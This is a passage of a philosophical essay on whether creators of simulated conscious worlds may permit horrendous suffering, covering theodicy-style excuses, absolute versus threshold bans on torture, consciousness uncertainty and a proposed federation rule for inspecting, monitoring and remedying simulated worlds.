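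We trust the grandmaster because she has won many games. Someone who already believes in a good God may trust him in the same way. But Schwitzgebel's objection to soul-making applies here too, because the maker's goodness is what is in question. The possibility of hidden reasons may therefore help defend a faith that rests on other grounds, but it gives little reason to believe that a simulator is good.

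Case A also limits what God's hidden reasons could be. The parents know what their daughter will gain, and the surgery is still wrong. If God's hidden reason were only another pure benefit, it would not make the horror permissible either. The reason would have to be of a different kind, such as preventing an even worse horror, but an all-powerful being would rarely have to allow one horror to prevent another.

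A human creator can normally explain her reasons, so she can't use this excuse or appeal to mystery. The excuse is more tempting when the creator is a machine that understands far more than we do. If the machine had cured many diseases and had always told us the truth when we could check, it might be sensible to trust it about a painful treatment whose purpose we did not understand.

Trusting the machine about horrors would be much riskier, because a cruel or mistaken machine could also claim to have hidden reasons, and the inhabitants would suffer if we wrongly believed it. Our inability to see a reason might make us slower to condemn the machine, but the machine would still need a reason good enough to justify the horror.

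### People who would not otherwise exist

The last excuse is that the victims would never have existed in a better world. Vitale thinks it plausible that his grandparents would never have met without the First World War. If so, neither Vitale nor his parents would have existed if God had prevented the war. Most of us could say something similar if we went back far enough, because even small changes in history affect who has children with whom, and when. Robert Adams, developing a suggestion of Leibniz's, argues that people whose lives are worth living have not been wronged by the evils before their birth, since they could not have existed without those evils.

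Vitale turns this idea into what he calls non-identity theodicy, in which God allows horrors because he wants to create and love particular people who could not exist otherwise. Creating these people does not avert a harm, because never existing does not harm a merely possible person. It is not a pure benefit either, because benefits improve the life of someone who exists anyway. The verdicts on Cases A and B therefore do not settle whether creating these people could justify a horror.

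The theodicy has one clear advantage over soul-making. A soul-making God seems wasteful, because he could have given people similar goods with much less suffering. But a God who loves particular people cannot simply replace them with others who would have been better off. Vitale compares this with marrying his wife, which he did because he loved her, not because she scored well against the alternatives.

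The philosopher Mark Wynn suggests that God could have created the same people without the horrors by removing the right sperm and eggs from each generation and uniting them by miracle. Vitale replies that men produce sperm years after they are born, from matter that depends on their surroundings, so the same sperm would probably not have existed in a very different world. If people are souls that God can join to any body, this reply fails, and Vitale relies instead on Robert Adams's idea that if another life contained almost nothing you care about in your own, it should not matter to you that it could have been yours.

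A simulator cannot love particular people before their history has produced them unless it already knows who they will be. Vitale sees a related problem for God, who may not be able to aim to create particular people if human choices are free. Vitale therefore offers a second version, in which God wants beings of our general type, with our biology, psychology and history. A human creator could have this aim too. But if she could make people who were a little less vulnerable and just as capable of love, her preference for our exact type would be a weak reason to expose anyone to torture.

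The excuse also works much better for evils before a person's birth than for evils during their life. If someone tortures you when you are forty, you already exist, so God could rescue you without undoing your existence. Robert Adams answers that you owe your existence to God's general policy of allowing evils, so it would be unfair to benefit from the policy and then demand that God abandon it when you suffer.

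This argument has some force. A woman who grew up in a town with high taxes and good schools cannot fairly refuse to pay those taxes herself. But there are limits to what a policy can demand of those who have benefited from it. If her grandparents had met at a public execution, she would owe her existence to it, but that would not entitle the town to torture her. Vitale accepts that God needs a good reason for the policy, since otherwise a good God would create people without the evils they suffer.

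Philosophers also disagree about how much harm the gift of existence can justify. The philosopher Derek Parfit thinks it makes no moral difference that a victim would not otherwise have existed. He imagines two medical programmes that would each prevent 1,000 cases of a disability every year. One treats women during pregnancy, so the same children avoid the disability. The other warns women to delay conception, so different children are born without it. Parfit thinks the programmes are equally worthwhile. Vitale objects that even treatment during pregnancy may change who the child becomes, in which case the comparison does not support Parfit's view.

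According to Vitale, Shiffrin thinks that giving someone a worthwhile life typically justifies less harm than a pure benefit does. Vitale thinks it justifies considerably more, and that life given by God justifies more still, perhaps enough to excuse the horrors of our world. But the God of his theodicy can make sure that everyone's life is worthwhile on the whole, which no programmer can guarantee.

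Without such a guarantee, the excuse would permit too much. The philosopher Gregory Kavka discussed parents who create a child to be a slave. If life as a slave is better than never existing, he thought, creating the child does not harm it. But on Vitale's account of harm, slavery is a bad condition for the child whatever the alternative was. A film studio might create a simulated actress, torture her for one scene, and then give her fifty pleasant years. It could truthfully tell her that it would never have made her without the scene. But once she existed, the studio could have cancelled the scene, and its unwillingness to create her without it does not excuse the torture.

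Non-identity is still the strongest of the four excuses. It best explains why a better world would not have been better for the people in this one, and it can help any creator to some extent. Someone who ran a faithful simulation of the twentieth century could truthfully tell most of the inhabitants born long after the Second World War that they would not exist without it. But she could not say this to the people who died in the camps, because they were already alive when the war began. She would have to explain why she did not save them, and if she knew the history before she started the simulation, it would not be enough to say that she had no way to step in.

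## Whether the ban should be absolute

None of these excuses entitles a creator to inflict a horror so that created minds can grow. But a creator might inflict one for a different purpose, such as preventing many other horrors, and a ban is absolute only if it forbids that too.

### Four ways to treat horrors

A creator could weigh horrors together with everything else, treating a horror as a very great evil that enough good can outweigh. The best argument for weighing is that it takes everyone into account. The philosopher Michael Levin (2018), who defends torture to prevent terrorist attacks, argues that if individuals matter so much, it is correspondingly important to protect the individuals whom terrorists threaten. The drawback is that small pleasures count as well. If a horror is worth −100 and each viewer of a broadcast gets enjoyment worth 0.001, an audience of more than 100,000 would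 justify torturing someone on air.

A creator could instead rank possible worlds by how few horrors they contain, and consider lesser goods such as pleasure, knowledge or growth only to break ties. No audience, however large, could then justify the broadcast. This suits Adams's view that ordinary goods are incommensurate with horrors, and it still lets a creator accept one horror to prevent two. However, worlds would hardly ever tie, so lesser goods would have almost no influence. The creator would have to prefer an empty world to one with billions of happy people and a single horror.

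On a threshold view, inflicting a horror is wrong unless refusing would be catastrophic. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On the Ethics of Torture* notes that many people who believe in strict moral rules accept such exceptions, like the follower of Kant who would lie to a Nazi hunting for Jews. In *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2008) thinks most people would let someone torture one innocent person for a year if nothing else could save a billion innocent people from the same treatment. Vitale reports the intuition that causing horrors is absolutely or almost absolutely wrong, and the "almost" leaves room for such a case. The threshold view rules out horrors in everyday situations without requiring anyone to allow a catastrophe, but nobody can say where the threshold lies.

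Under an absolute ban, no amount of good justifies an exception. Its appeal is that every person can count on never being sacrificed for somebody else's plan. The four treatments disagree about whether a creator may torture one innocent person if it can't achieve its purpose any other way.

| Treatment | To entertain a vast audience? | To prevent two similar tortures? | To prevent a billion similar tortures? |
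|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing | Yes, if the audience is large enough | Yes | Yes |
| Priority over lesser goods | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ban up to a threshold | No | No | Yes |
| Absolute ban | No | No | No |

### Ivan Karamazov and Abrams

In a famous scene from Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would agree to build a world of lasting human happiness if he had to torture one small child to do it, and Alyosha says no. As Kilby puts Ivan's position, no final harmony can justify the cruel suffering and death of even a single child.

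Ivan asks Alyosha whether, as a creator, he would torture one child to make humanity happy. Most readers share Alyosha's refusal, and it counts heavily against soul-making. But the torture in Ivan's case would make people happy, not save other children from torture. Someone who gives preventing horrors priority over lesser goods would also refuse, and so would almost anyone who holds a threshold view. Ivan's case therefore does not show that the ban should be absolute.

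In a 1981 essay, reprinted in Nino's *Rights* (1992), Alan Gewirth calls a right absolute if nothing can ever justify infringing it. He does not let defenders of absolute rights describe a right as holding "except when there would be a disaster", because disasters are what test whether it is absolute.

In Gewirth's example, political extremists with nuclear weapons threaten to destroy a distant city unless a young lawyer named Abrams publicly tortures his mother to death. They have already murdered several prominent residents, so the threat is credible. Gewirth thinks Abrams must refuse, since torturing her would treat her merely as a means to other people's safety.

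The residents also have a right to life, so Gewirth has to explain why Abrams does not violate it. He appeals to the "principle of the intervening action". The residents will die only if the terrorists knowingly go on to kill them, so the terrorists are responsible and Abrams is not. Similarly, Gewirth thinks Martin Luther King Jr. was not to blame for the riots and deaths that followed his demonstrations, because his opponents' actions came in between. Gewirth does not rely on Abrams's lack of intent, because industrialists who knowingly release poisonous chemicals are responsible for any resulting deaths even though they do not intend them. Nor does he rely on the claim that Abrams only lets the residents die, because a person who can easily throw a rope to a drowning man has a duty to throw it.

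Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) explains that Gewirth also wants Abrams to care about consequences, as long as he never tortures his mother. Abrams should consider that the terrorists may bomb the city anyway and that giving in would invite further demands. The authorities can negotiate and search for the weapons. This advice is sensible, but it makes the case easier by suggesting that the city may survive his refusal. The difficult question is what Abrams should do if he knows it won't.

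Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, questions whether the intervening-action principle would give the right result if Abrams refused a much less important demand, such as wearing a silly hat. If the terrorists then destroyed the city, he could hardly deny responsibility for the deaths because someone else had pressed the button. Gewirth himself says people should break a minor promise to save hostages. So if anything justifies Abrams's refusal to torture his mother, it must be how terrible the torture would be. Discussion notes from Pomona College add that the principle would make Abrams completely responsible for his mother's death if he gave in, even though the terrorists had forced the choice on him.

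The principle also excuses creators too easily. A man who pays for a murder could use it to shift all the blame to the killer, and a creator who stages a massacre could use it to shift all the blame to the guards. Gewirth could avoid this by limiting the principle to people who do not want the harm to happen. Even then, it would not apply to natural threats. If a programmer refused to act when a software fault was about to put a million simulated people in agony, no one else's choice would come between the refusal and the suffering.

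Gewirth extends his conclusion from mothers to all innocent people, who he thinks have an absolute right not to become the intended victims of a homicidal project. He adds that people and institutions may never degrade anyone, guilty or innocent, by treating them as if they had no rights or dignity. This second prohibition comes closer to a ban on horrors, since many horrors involve no killing.

### The bans on torture in international law

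International law already contains absolute bans. Article 2(2) of the UN Convention against Torture (1984) rules out war, political instability and every other public emergency as justifications for torture. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits both torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, and governments may not suspend it even in an emergency.

*Gäfgen v. Germany* was a severe test of Article 3. In October 2002, German police threatened Magnus Gäfgen with considerable pain if he did not tell them where to find a boy he had kidnapped. Gäfgen complained to the European Court of Human Rights that this was torture. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Threat of Torture during Interrogation Amounts to Inhuman Treatment*, the court's Grand Chamber decided that the threat was not cruel enough to count as torture but was inhuman treatment, which still violated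 Article 3. Ast, in *The Gäfgen Judgment of the European Court of Human Rights*, explains that the judgment of 1 June 2010 allows no exemption from the prohibition of torture, even when another person's life is at risk. The court's reason, in a passage quoted by Strasbourg Observers (2020), was that there can be "no weighing of other interests against article 3".

All 23 judges who heard the case at its two stages agreed that the ban had no exceptions. None of them considered whether the boy's rights under Article 3 might conflict with those of his kidnapper, Gäfgen. This omission will surprise anyone who thinks such rights should be weighed against each other, but it makes more sense if Article 3 mainly limits what the police may do. The police violated it by threatening Gäfgen, and would not have violated it merely by failing to find the boy in time.

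The judgment settles what European police may legally do but not what morality requires. A law has to work when ordinary officials apply it, so it may need to be stricter than the moral principle behind it.

### Worlds with a small risk of horror

If every inhabitant of a simulated world has an independent one-in-a-million chance of suffering a horror, adding many more inhabitants greatly increases the chance that at least one of them will suffer one.

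| Inhabitants | Expected number of horrors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | practically 100% |

A ban on every risk of horror would forbid even the village of a thousand people. A ban on worlds that are almost certain to contain a horror would permit the village but forbid every large world, however good life was for nearly everyone there. Both results are hard to accept, because each inhabitant's risk is much lower than the risk parents take when they have a child.

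An absolutist might say that the ban applies only when the probability is high enough. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, illustrate the general problem with a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. A rescuer can save them only by shooting the skier, but does not know whether the skier is doing it on purpose. If killing an innocent person is absolutely wrong, how sure of the skier's guilt does the rescuer have to be? McMahan argues that a theory that permits the killing despite a 5% chance of innocence can hardly claim to prohibit killing the innocent absolutely. A theory that demands certainty would in practice forbid all intentional killing, because nobody is ever certain.

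Cut-offs also give strange results when risks add up. Suppose a creator may start any world in which the chance of a horror is no more than 0.1%. She may then start a thousand villages of a thousand people each, every one with a 0.1% chance of a horror. Each launch obeys the rule, but the chance of a horror somewhere is 63%, the same as in a single world of a million people, which the rule forbids. A limit of one in a million for each inhabitant would solve this problem, but it would permit a programmer to torture one of her million inhabitants, chosen at random.

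The absolutist's best reply is to ban acts rather than outcomes. Gewirth defends a right not to be an *intended* victim, so an accident does not violate it. A creator who starts a world with playgrounds and old age tortures nobody, even if she is practically certain that some of its inhabitants will suffer horrors. She needs a good justification for exposing them to that risk, but she may weigh it against the value of their lives, as parents do.

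Another advantage of a ban on acts is that a creator can always obey it by not torturing anyone. A ban on outcomes would sometimes be impossible to obey, because if two prisoners are about to be tortured and she can reach only one, a horror will happen whatever she does. McMahan sees a similar problem with the rule that one must never kill an innocent person. There may be situations where every option kills someone, so the rule makes sense only if it is limited to cases where another option exists.

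But a ban limited to intended horrors would miss creators who do not care whether they cause them. A game designer may think there is a 30% chance that his characters feel pain and set them on fire anyway, not to hurt them but because the flames look good. Another rule would have to cover recklessness, and since risk comes in degrees, that rule could not be absolute. An absolutist who limits the ban to avoid the problem of large worlds must therefore leave many horrors to ordinary weighing.

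### Where severe suffering becomes horrendous

Suffering comes in degrees too. McMahan asks people who think torture is always wrong why nothing could ever justify inflicting pain just above their threshold for torture, when a good reason can justify inflicting slightly less pain, just below it. He doubts they have a satisfactory answer. He also notes that the problem pushes them to set the threshold rather high, because nobody thinks twisting someone's arm is wrong whatever the consequences.

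A spectrum argument, of the kind the philosopher Larry Temkin is known for, raises the difficulty in another way. Imagine a hundred levels of suffering, from a year of torture at level 100 down to a year of mild headache at level 1. It seems worse for ten people to suffer at level 99 than for one person to suffer at level 100, and worse still for a hundred people to suffer at level 98. If we continue to level 1, we have to conclude that it is worse for 10⁹⁹ people to have a mild headache for a year than for one person to be tortured for a year.

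Someone who weighs all evils together can accept this conclusion, but anyone who gives horrors priority over lesser evils must reject it. They could deny that A must be worse than C whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, but this would disrupt a lot of ordinary reasoning about what is best. Otherwise they must find a step where suffering becomes slightly milder and no number of extra sufferers makes up for the difference. It is very hard to believe that any particular step is like this. But it is also hard to believe that any number of headaches could be as bad as torture, so the argument shows that every view has an awkward consequence more than it refutes the priority view.

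An absolutist can soften McMahan's objection by making the ban gradually stricter as suffering increases. Suppose that inflicting suffering at level *s* on one person is permissible only if it spares at least 100/(100 − *s*) people the same suffering. It must then spare two people at level 50, a hundred at level 99 and a thousand at level 99.9. At level 100, no number is enough. This avoids a sudden jump at level 100, because suffering just below it is already extremely difficult to justify. But an equally smooth formula could make the ban absolute at level 101, or at no level. The absolutist still has to explain why the ban becomes absolute where it does, and why it becomes absolute at all.

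Another reply is that an arbitrary line, such as a speed limit or a voting age, may be better than no line. This is a good reason to put a sharp line in a rule that people have to apply, but a poor reason to think that crossing it is wrong whatever the consequences. Any sensible person would let someone vote a day early if that would save a city from destruction.

The European Convention prohibits lesser mistreatment along with torture, so the boundary between them matters less. In *Gäfgen*, the judges disagreed with the applicant that the threat was torture but still found that it violated Article 3. A rule for creators could likewise ban severe mistreatment well short of a horror, so that a creator would gain nothing by arguing that a particular cruelty was not quite a horror. But lowering the line makes it harder to believe that the ban is morally absolute, because humiliating one person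 for an afternoon would surely be right if it were the only way to save a city.

### One horror to prevent many

A ban on acts easily resolves some conflicts. An operator might be able to stop a massacre of a thousand people only by leaving one inhabitant in a torturer's hands. She would not be torturing anyone herself, so the ban would let her stop the massacre. If she had to carry out the torture to save the thousand, the ban would forbid it.

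The philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of "side constraints" explains why the operator might have to refuse. In an essay in Nino's collection, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart describes how Nozick treats rights as limits on what each of us may do, not as goals to maximise. On this view, a ban on torture forbids the operator to torture but doesn't require her to minimise the total amount of torture. Nozick connects this with the fact that people lead separate lives, so a thousand victims are not one person who suffers a thousand times as much.

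Hart agrees that ignoring the separateness of persons is a serious mistake, but objects that Nozick uses the idea to condemn even taxes that relieve great suffering at a small cost. Similarly, the separateness of persons is a good reason not to treat one inhabitant merely as a means of benefiting the others, but it doesn't show that the number of victims never matters, since each of the others is also a separate person with only one life. Hart adds that Nozick may allow an exception for avoiding catastrophe, in which case Nozick's own view would have a threshold.

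An absolute ban would also protect torturers. McMahan considers a man who is about to torture a child and can be stopped only by torturing him, though less severely than he would torture the child. Absolutists must leave the child to suffer. McMahan thinks this is unjust, because the man has made it unavoidable that one of them will suffer, and so he should be the one who does. A terrorist who has planted a bomb may similarly lose his right not to be tortured, though his small child has done nothing to lose that right. Steinhoff (2006), in *Torture*, extends the permission to torture beyond bombs to "Dirty Harry" cases, named after a film in which a detective tortures a kidnapper to find his victim.

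A creator with full control of its world would seldom need to cause someone terrible pain to protect others. McMahan imagines a device that disables an attacker from a distance by causing him terrible pain while a child escapes. A programmer could pause the attacker instead. If she understood how a simulated terrorist's brain stored memories, she could also read them and would have no reason to torture him for information. An absolute ban would therefore usually limit her ability to protect others less than it would limit a police officer's.

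The most serious threats might come from outside the simulation. A blackmailer with enough computing power could threaten to torture a billion copied minds unless the programmer tortured one of her inhabitants. Gewirth quotes the philosopher Philippa Foot's warning that if we must do wrong whenever someone threatens to do something worse, anybody can make us do wrong with a threat. A programmer known for never giving in would give blackmailers less reason to try. Deterrence is a strong argument for a firm policy, but it depends on the policy's consequences, and it does not help if the threat comes from a software fault.

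If refusing really would condemn a billion people to a year of torture, and nothing else could save them, it is hard to believe the programmer ought to refuse. She could say someone else would be responsible for their suffering, but that would be little comfort to them. So the threshold view seems more plausible than an absolute ban as an account of what is right and wrong. But the exception is very narrow. It depends on the horrors the programmer would prevent, so a soul-making creator could not use it by pointing to a billion people who would become kinder.

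### Creators who judge their own exceptions

Someone who believes that morality allows rare exceptions can still want a rule that allows none. McMahan thinks that torture could be justifiable in principle but that the law should prohibit it without exception, because officials considering it "are their own judges". Officials with unjust aims usually think their aims are just, and even those with good aims are tempted to see a justification where there is none. Hardly any torture in history seems to have been justified, so McMahan expects that people would mostly use a legal permission when they should not.

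Suppose creators claim an exception to the ban 1,000 times, and only one claim is sound, because inflicting that horror would prevent 100 others. If the ban allows exceptions, the creators inflict 1,000 horrors and prevent 100. If the ban is absolute and they obey it, they inflict none and the 100 horrors happen, so there are 900 fewer horrors altogether.

The result would be different if the sound exception prevented a billion horrors. McMahan answers that we don't need to write an exception for a case like that. People are often tempted to torture for much smaller stakes, so he thinks there is no danger that moral scruples will make them stand by while a city is destroyed. This seems right about human beings, but it may not be true of a machine designed to follow the rule no matter what happens. Its designers would have to accept that it might follow the rule in the one case where it should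 not.

*Gäfgen* shows how even well-meaning officials can go wrong. The police had the right man and threatened him to save a child, but he had already killed the boy. McMahan lists other ways torture for information can fail. The prisoner may know nothing, he may lie to make the pain stop, or there may be no plot to discover.

A creator might make fewer factual mistakes than the police, but it would have more opportunity to favour its own project. Its victims may have nobody outside their world to complain to. A soul-making creator faces a further temptation, because it can describe almost any suffering as good for the sufferer. It might also redefine the evil that the rule forbids. McMahan calls the definition of torture in the Bush administration's "Bybee memo" preposterous, and a creator that could decide what counts as a horror might choose a definition that is no better.

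Some creators will think they are exceptionally trustworthy. McMahan discusses Americans who believed the United States could permit carefully limited torture without encouraging cruel governments to do the same. He compares this to preaching vegetarianism while enjoying a steak. A company that permitted horrendous evils in a few cases, even for excellent reasons, would have similar difficulty persuading its competitors to ban them entirely.

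McMahan accepts that an absolute rule against torture has a real drawback. He compares it to gun control, which may occasionally leave someone without the best means of defence against an armed criminal but makes people safer overall. He thinks we can defend the rule without pretending that torture is always morally wrong, and he expects ordinary people to find the practical argument more convincing than a moral doctrine fit for saints.

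The case for the rule can therefore succeed even if moral absolutism is false, but unlike moral absolutism, it depends on facts about creators. If other people could thoroughly check a creator's judgement and had good reason to trust it, there would be less reason to deny that creator every exception. At present nobody knows how to identify such a creator, and a creator's own assurance that it can be trusted would be very weak evidence.

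A creator may keep the rule and later discover that a single horror would have prevented many. McMahan would tell people who refused to torture a prisoner, and later learned that he could have helped them prevent an attack, that they acted rightly on the evidence they had. In the great majority of situations that looked just like theirs, torture would have been useless or unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to the creator, who would also have acted rightly but been unlucky.

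## What a rule protecting simulated inhabitants must settle

If creators should not judge their own exceptions to the rule, someone else has to enforce it. Suppose a federation lets its many self-governing communities choose their own laws, schools and religion, but can inspect their computers and enforce a few rules about the worlds they create. One community values compassion above everything else. It runs a faithful simulation of a seventeenth-century war, with 100,000 conscious inhabitants, because it believes people who live through such a war learn to care for one another.

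Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, estimates about a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible within a century if technological progress continues. If they do, he sees about a 40% chance that people will run them in large numbers without realising that anyone inside is conscious, and about a 5% chance that a universal ban will prevent them. These are one philosopher's guesses, but they are a reason to want a rule that works for careless creators as well as well-meaning ones.

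### What the ban would require of the community

The ban would forbid a faithful simulation of the war. The community knows from the historical record that soldiers will torture prisoners and that a besieged town will starve. On Vitale's definitions, it causes these horrors by starting the program, even though nobody in the community orders any torture. The community may say that it wants only the compassion and would be glad if the torture never happened. The federation should not have to investigate whether this is true, so its rule should cover every horror that a creator knows will follow from starting a program.

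The community could still simulate a milder war. Its inhabitants could share food in a hungry winter, hide their neighbours from recruiting officers and nurse the wounded, while the operators changed the history whenever it would lead to a horror. For example, they could make the besieged town surrender before anyone starved. A historian would learn less from this version, but the community wanted to teach compassion, and the milder war would still give people plenty of chances to show it. If the community also wanted the true history, it could compute that separately, without conscious inhabitants.

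Even the milder war could be very bad for some people in it. A nineteen-year-old killed instantly by a musket ball loses decades of life, but his nineteen happy years may still have been a great good to him, so his death may not be a horror on Adams's definition. A community could kill thousands of conscious soldiers in this way without breaking a rule against horrors, so the federation would need a separate rule about killing.

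### Who counts as an inhabitant

The inhabitants of this war are conscious by assumption. A federation inspector could not assume this, and the community might deny it.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) show in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that informed people could disagree enormously about such a case. Their statistical model combines the plausibility of different kinds of theory of consciousness with evidence about a particular system. For current language models, its probability of consciousness ranges from below 1% to roughly 80%, depending on the assumptions. They stress that this is not an established range and only shows how much the assumptions matter. In their model, evidence about a system's fine-grained organisation counts for more than evidence about its outward behaviour. A simulated war that reproduced every soldier's brain in detail would therefore raise more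 concern than one in which a chatbot spoke the soldiers' lines.

The federation can't wait for the science to settle. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel argues that we will make thousands or millions of disputably conscious AI systems before we know whether they are conscious. His *Debatable AI Persons* considers five ways to treat such systems: no rights, full rights, rights like an animal's, rights weighted by the probability that they are persons, and "patchy" rights, which presumably means some of a person's rights but not others. Suppose a group of systems is 15% likely to be persons. If we gave them full rights, we would have to save two of them rather than one human being in an emergency, and give them a path to the vote. If we weighted their rights by probability, seven of them would outweigh one human being, since 7 × 0.15 = 1.05.

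Patchy rights seem best for the war, because some rights burden other people much more than others. Saving two beings who may not be persons could mean letting a human die, and giving millions of them the vote could decide an election. To avoid torturing them, the community would have to give up one version of its war. If there is a 15% chance that all 100,000 inhabitants are conscious, the expected number of conscious victims is in the thousands even if only a third of the inhabitants suffer a horror. The federation could reasonably protect them from horrors now and decide later whether to let them vote.

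The rule still needs a test that an inspector can apply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that regulations should arguably not require agreement about which systems are conscious. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts AI systems by observable traits, such as consistent goals, a stable personality and the ability to learn. The federation could use similar traits to decide which worlds to inspect. They would be a poor final test, because a builder could give an unconscious character a personality or leave the personality out of a mind that feels agony. It would be better to require the creator of a suspicious world to show that nobody inside is likely to be conscious.

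Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) go further in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, advising against creating any AI if it is unclear whether it deserves moral consideration similar to that of humans. Under this policy, the community should fill its war either with characters who are clearly unconscious or with people who are clearly conscious, and treat those people accordingly.

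### Listing acts or watching minds

The simplest ban would be a list of forbidden acts, such as torture, deliberate starvation, rape and forcing people to kill their relatives. The community could read the list before writing any code, and an inspector could compare it with the planned course of the war. But people differ in what they can recover from. If soldiers burn down two brothers' farm, one may rebuild it while the other never again finds anything worth doing. Adding farm burning to the list would protect the second brother, but it would also rule out almost every war.

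The federation could instead require operators to monitor each mind and step in when someone is close to breaking. A strategy called Access, Monitor, Prevent suggests what this would take. It permits only advanced digital minds whose experiences we can infer from our own. A mind qualifies if a series of small replacements could in principle turn it into a normal human brain, with each step replacing no more than a tenth of the system and preserving its function. If such a mind's experience were very different from a human's, it would have to change at some point in the series, and by switching the parts back and forth at that point, engineers could make a person's experience flicker without the person noticing. This is hard to believe, so the mind's experience is probably similar to ours, if it has any. Operators could then watch for the patterns that accompany suffering in humans and intervene.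 Accurately simulated brains are good candidates for passing the replacement test, but most machine-learning systems would fail.

Monitoring would detect torment much better than it would detect horrors. A contented slave would show no distress, and the second brother's despair might become visible only months after the fire, too late to prevent it. But a very sensitive monitor would interrupt almost everything. In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) defines negative experience as any conscious experience that a system would avoid if it had a choice, and a cold march before breakfast fits that definition. If operators prevented every such experience, even the mildest soul-making would be impossible.

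Constant monitoring also means that somebody is always reading the inhabitants' minds. Most of us would object if a government did this to us, even for our own protection. An automatic alarm that responded only to extreme suffering and kept no other records would be less intrusive.

It would be sensible to combine the list, which would rule out things nobody should have to undergo, however resilient, with the alarm, which would catch torment no one had foreseen. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests also requiring that sentient digital minds can express their interests accurately and say if they want to leave their circumstances. This is hard to apply in the war, because the inhabitants don't know there is anywhere else to go. But if a farmer prays every night for the war to end, the operators could at least take this as a reason to check how he is living.

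### Horrors that inhabitants commit

A rule that covered only the community's own treatment of the inhabitants could permit the whole war, because the soldiers who do the torturing are inhabitants themselves. The rule must therefore also require the community to stop inhabitants from inflicting horrors on one another.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, think that whoever runs a simulated world has "the obligations of a god", probably including making sure its inhabitants don't suffer needlessly. The war community could accept this and reply that the suffering in its world is not needless, because it teaches compassion. The rule should therefore require operators to prevent horrors whether or not they serve the community's purpose.

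The amount of policing would depend on the world. In a faithful simulation of the war, operators would have to jam locks and misdirect patrols every day. After a few hundred rescues, the war would no longer resemble the one in the records, so the community might as well run the milder version. In a peaceful village, operators might only have to keep the alarm on. They should leave theft, insults and most fights to the villagers' own courts, because villagers whose creator settled every quarrel would have little responsibility for one another.

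The operators' duty should cover horrors that they would have noticed if they had been watching properly, though nobody could reasonably expect them to foresee every accident.

### Volunteers who forget that they volunteered

The community might offer to replace the created inhabitants with its own members. Saad notes that simulated testing could allow participants' consent to be obtained, and a war fought by volunteers seems much easier to defend. But volunteers who remember that the war is a simulation may not learn what the community wants to teach them, so it would suppress their memories until the simulation ends.

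Suppose Marta agrees to spend five years in the war as a farmer. In the third year, soldiers torture her to find out where she has hidden her grain. She begs them to stop, and she would leave the simulation if she knew she could. The community has her signed consent, but people who consent to something terrible should normally be able to change their minds, and she no longer can. A surgical patient under anaesthetic can't withdraw consent either, but feels nothing, whereas Marta is awake and desperate for the torture to end. We would not expect a court to enforce a contract to undergo torture against the wishes of the person who signed it.

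A ban on horrors could permit a different version, in which the operators woke Marta as soon as she sincerely wanted to stop, or as soon as her suffering came close to torment. She could still go through a real ordeal, with hunger and fear.

The volunteer who becomes one of the soldiers also needs protection. Without his memories, he may turn out to be a man who tortures Marta for her grain, and he will wake up knowing this about himself. She may even be his neighbour. He accepted some risk of an unpleasant discovery, but taking part in torture could do him the kind of damage Adams describes. An operator who woke Marta early enough would protect him as well.

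Consent also has to come from someone who had a fair chance to refuse. In their 2020 chapter, Schwitzgebel and Garza compare two conscious spacecraft that dive into the Sun to collect scientific data. Sun Probe comes into existence with an overwhelming desire to make the dive. Second Probe grows up among other robots, explores other values and eventually chooses the same mission. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe's choice is more fully its own. By the same reasoning, the community could not fill its war with minds it had designed to volunteer. The federation should also worry about members who have heard since childhood that only cowards refuse. It could require them to spend a year in another community before they sign.

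### What the community owes after a breach

Suppose that inspectors discover the faithful war in its third year. Twenty thousand inhabitants have died, some under torture, and 80,000 are still alive. The community offers to delete the program that evening. Deletion would end the suffering, but only by killing the survivors. Somebody in torment whom nobody can help may be better off dead, but the operators can help these people by pausing the program and later restarting it without the armies.

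The community may argue that it can delete the inhabitants because they owe their existence to it. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) answer this with the case of Ana and Vijay, who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday because they would rather buy a boat than keep supporting him. The parents offer the obviously terrible excuse that he has had a happy life and that they would never have had him if they had expected to pay for him until he was eighteen. Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that giving the child life does not entitle his parents to end it, and that creating a conscious AI with human capacities is about as serious and irrevocable as having a child.

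They accept that copies may make a difference. Killing one of five almost identical beings ten minutes after they split from a single being seems less tragic than killing a being who has no copies. So it might be less bad to delete a second copy of the war that someone started by mistake ten minutes ago. But the 80,000 survivors have three years of experience that no copy shares, and restarting the war from a saved version would not make up for killing them.

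Saved copies could still help some of the dead. If the operators saved a copy of a soldier an hour before a musket ball killed him, they could let him carry on from that point, and he would lose only the hour.

The survivors would need food, safety and treatment, and probably an honest explanation of their world if they wanted one. The community should pay for their care, but the federation should appoint somebody else to provide it. The federation could also require a deposit before any launch. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot that costs $10 a month to maintain. At that price, supporting 100,000 inhabitants for fifty years would cost $600 million. Such a deposit would discourage careless launches, but it would also prevent poorer communities from creating good worlds.

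### Communities that value ordeal or punishment

The war community's more principled complaint is that the federation claims to let communities live as they like, but its rule seems to favour one view of the good life, in which safety matters more than ordeal. Some communities believe comfort makes people shallow, or that wrongdoers deserve terrible punishments. They may not see why they should have to build worlds to suit people who disagree.

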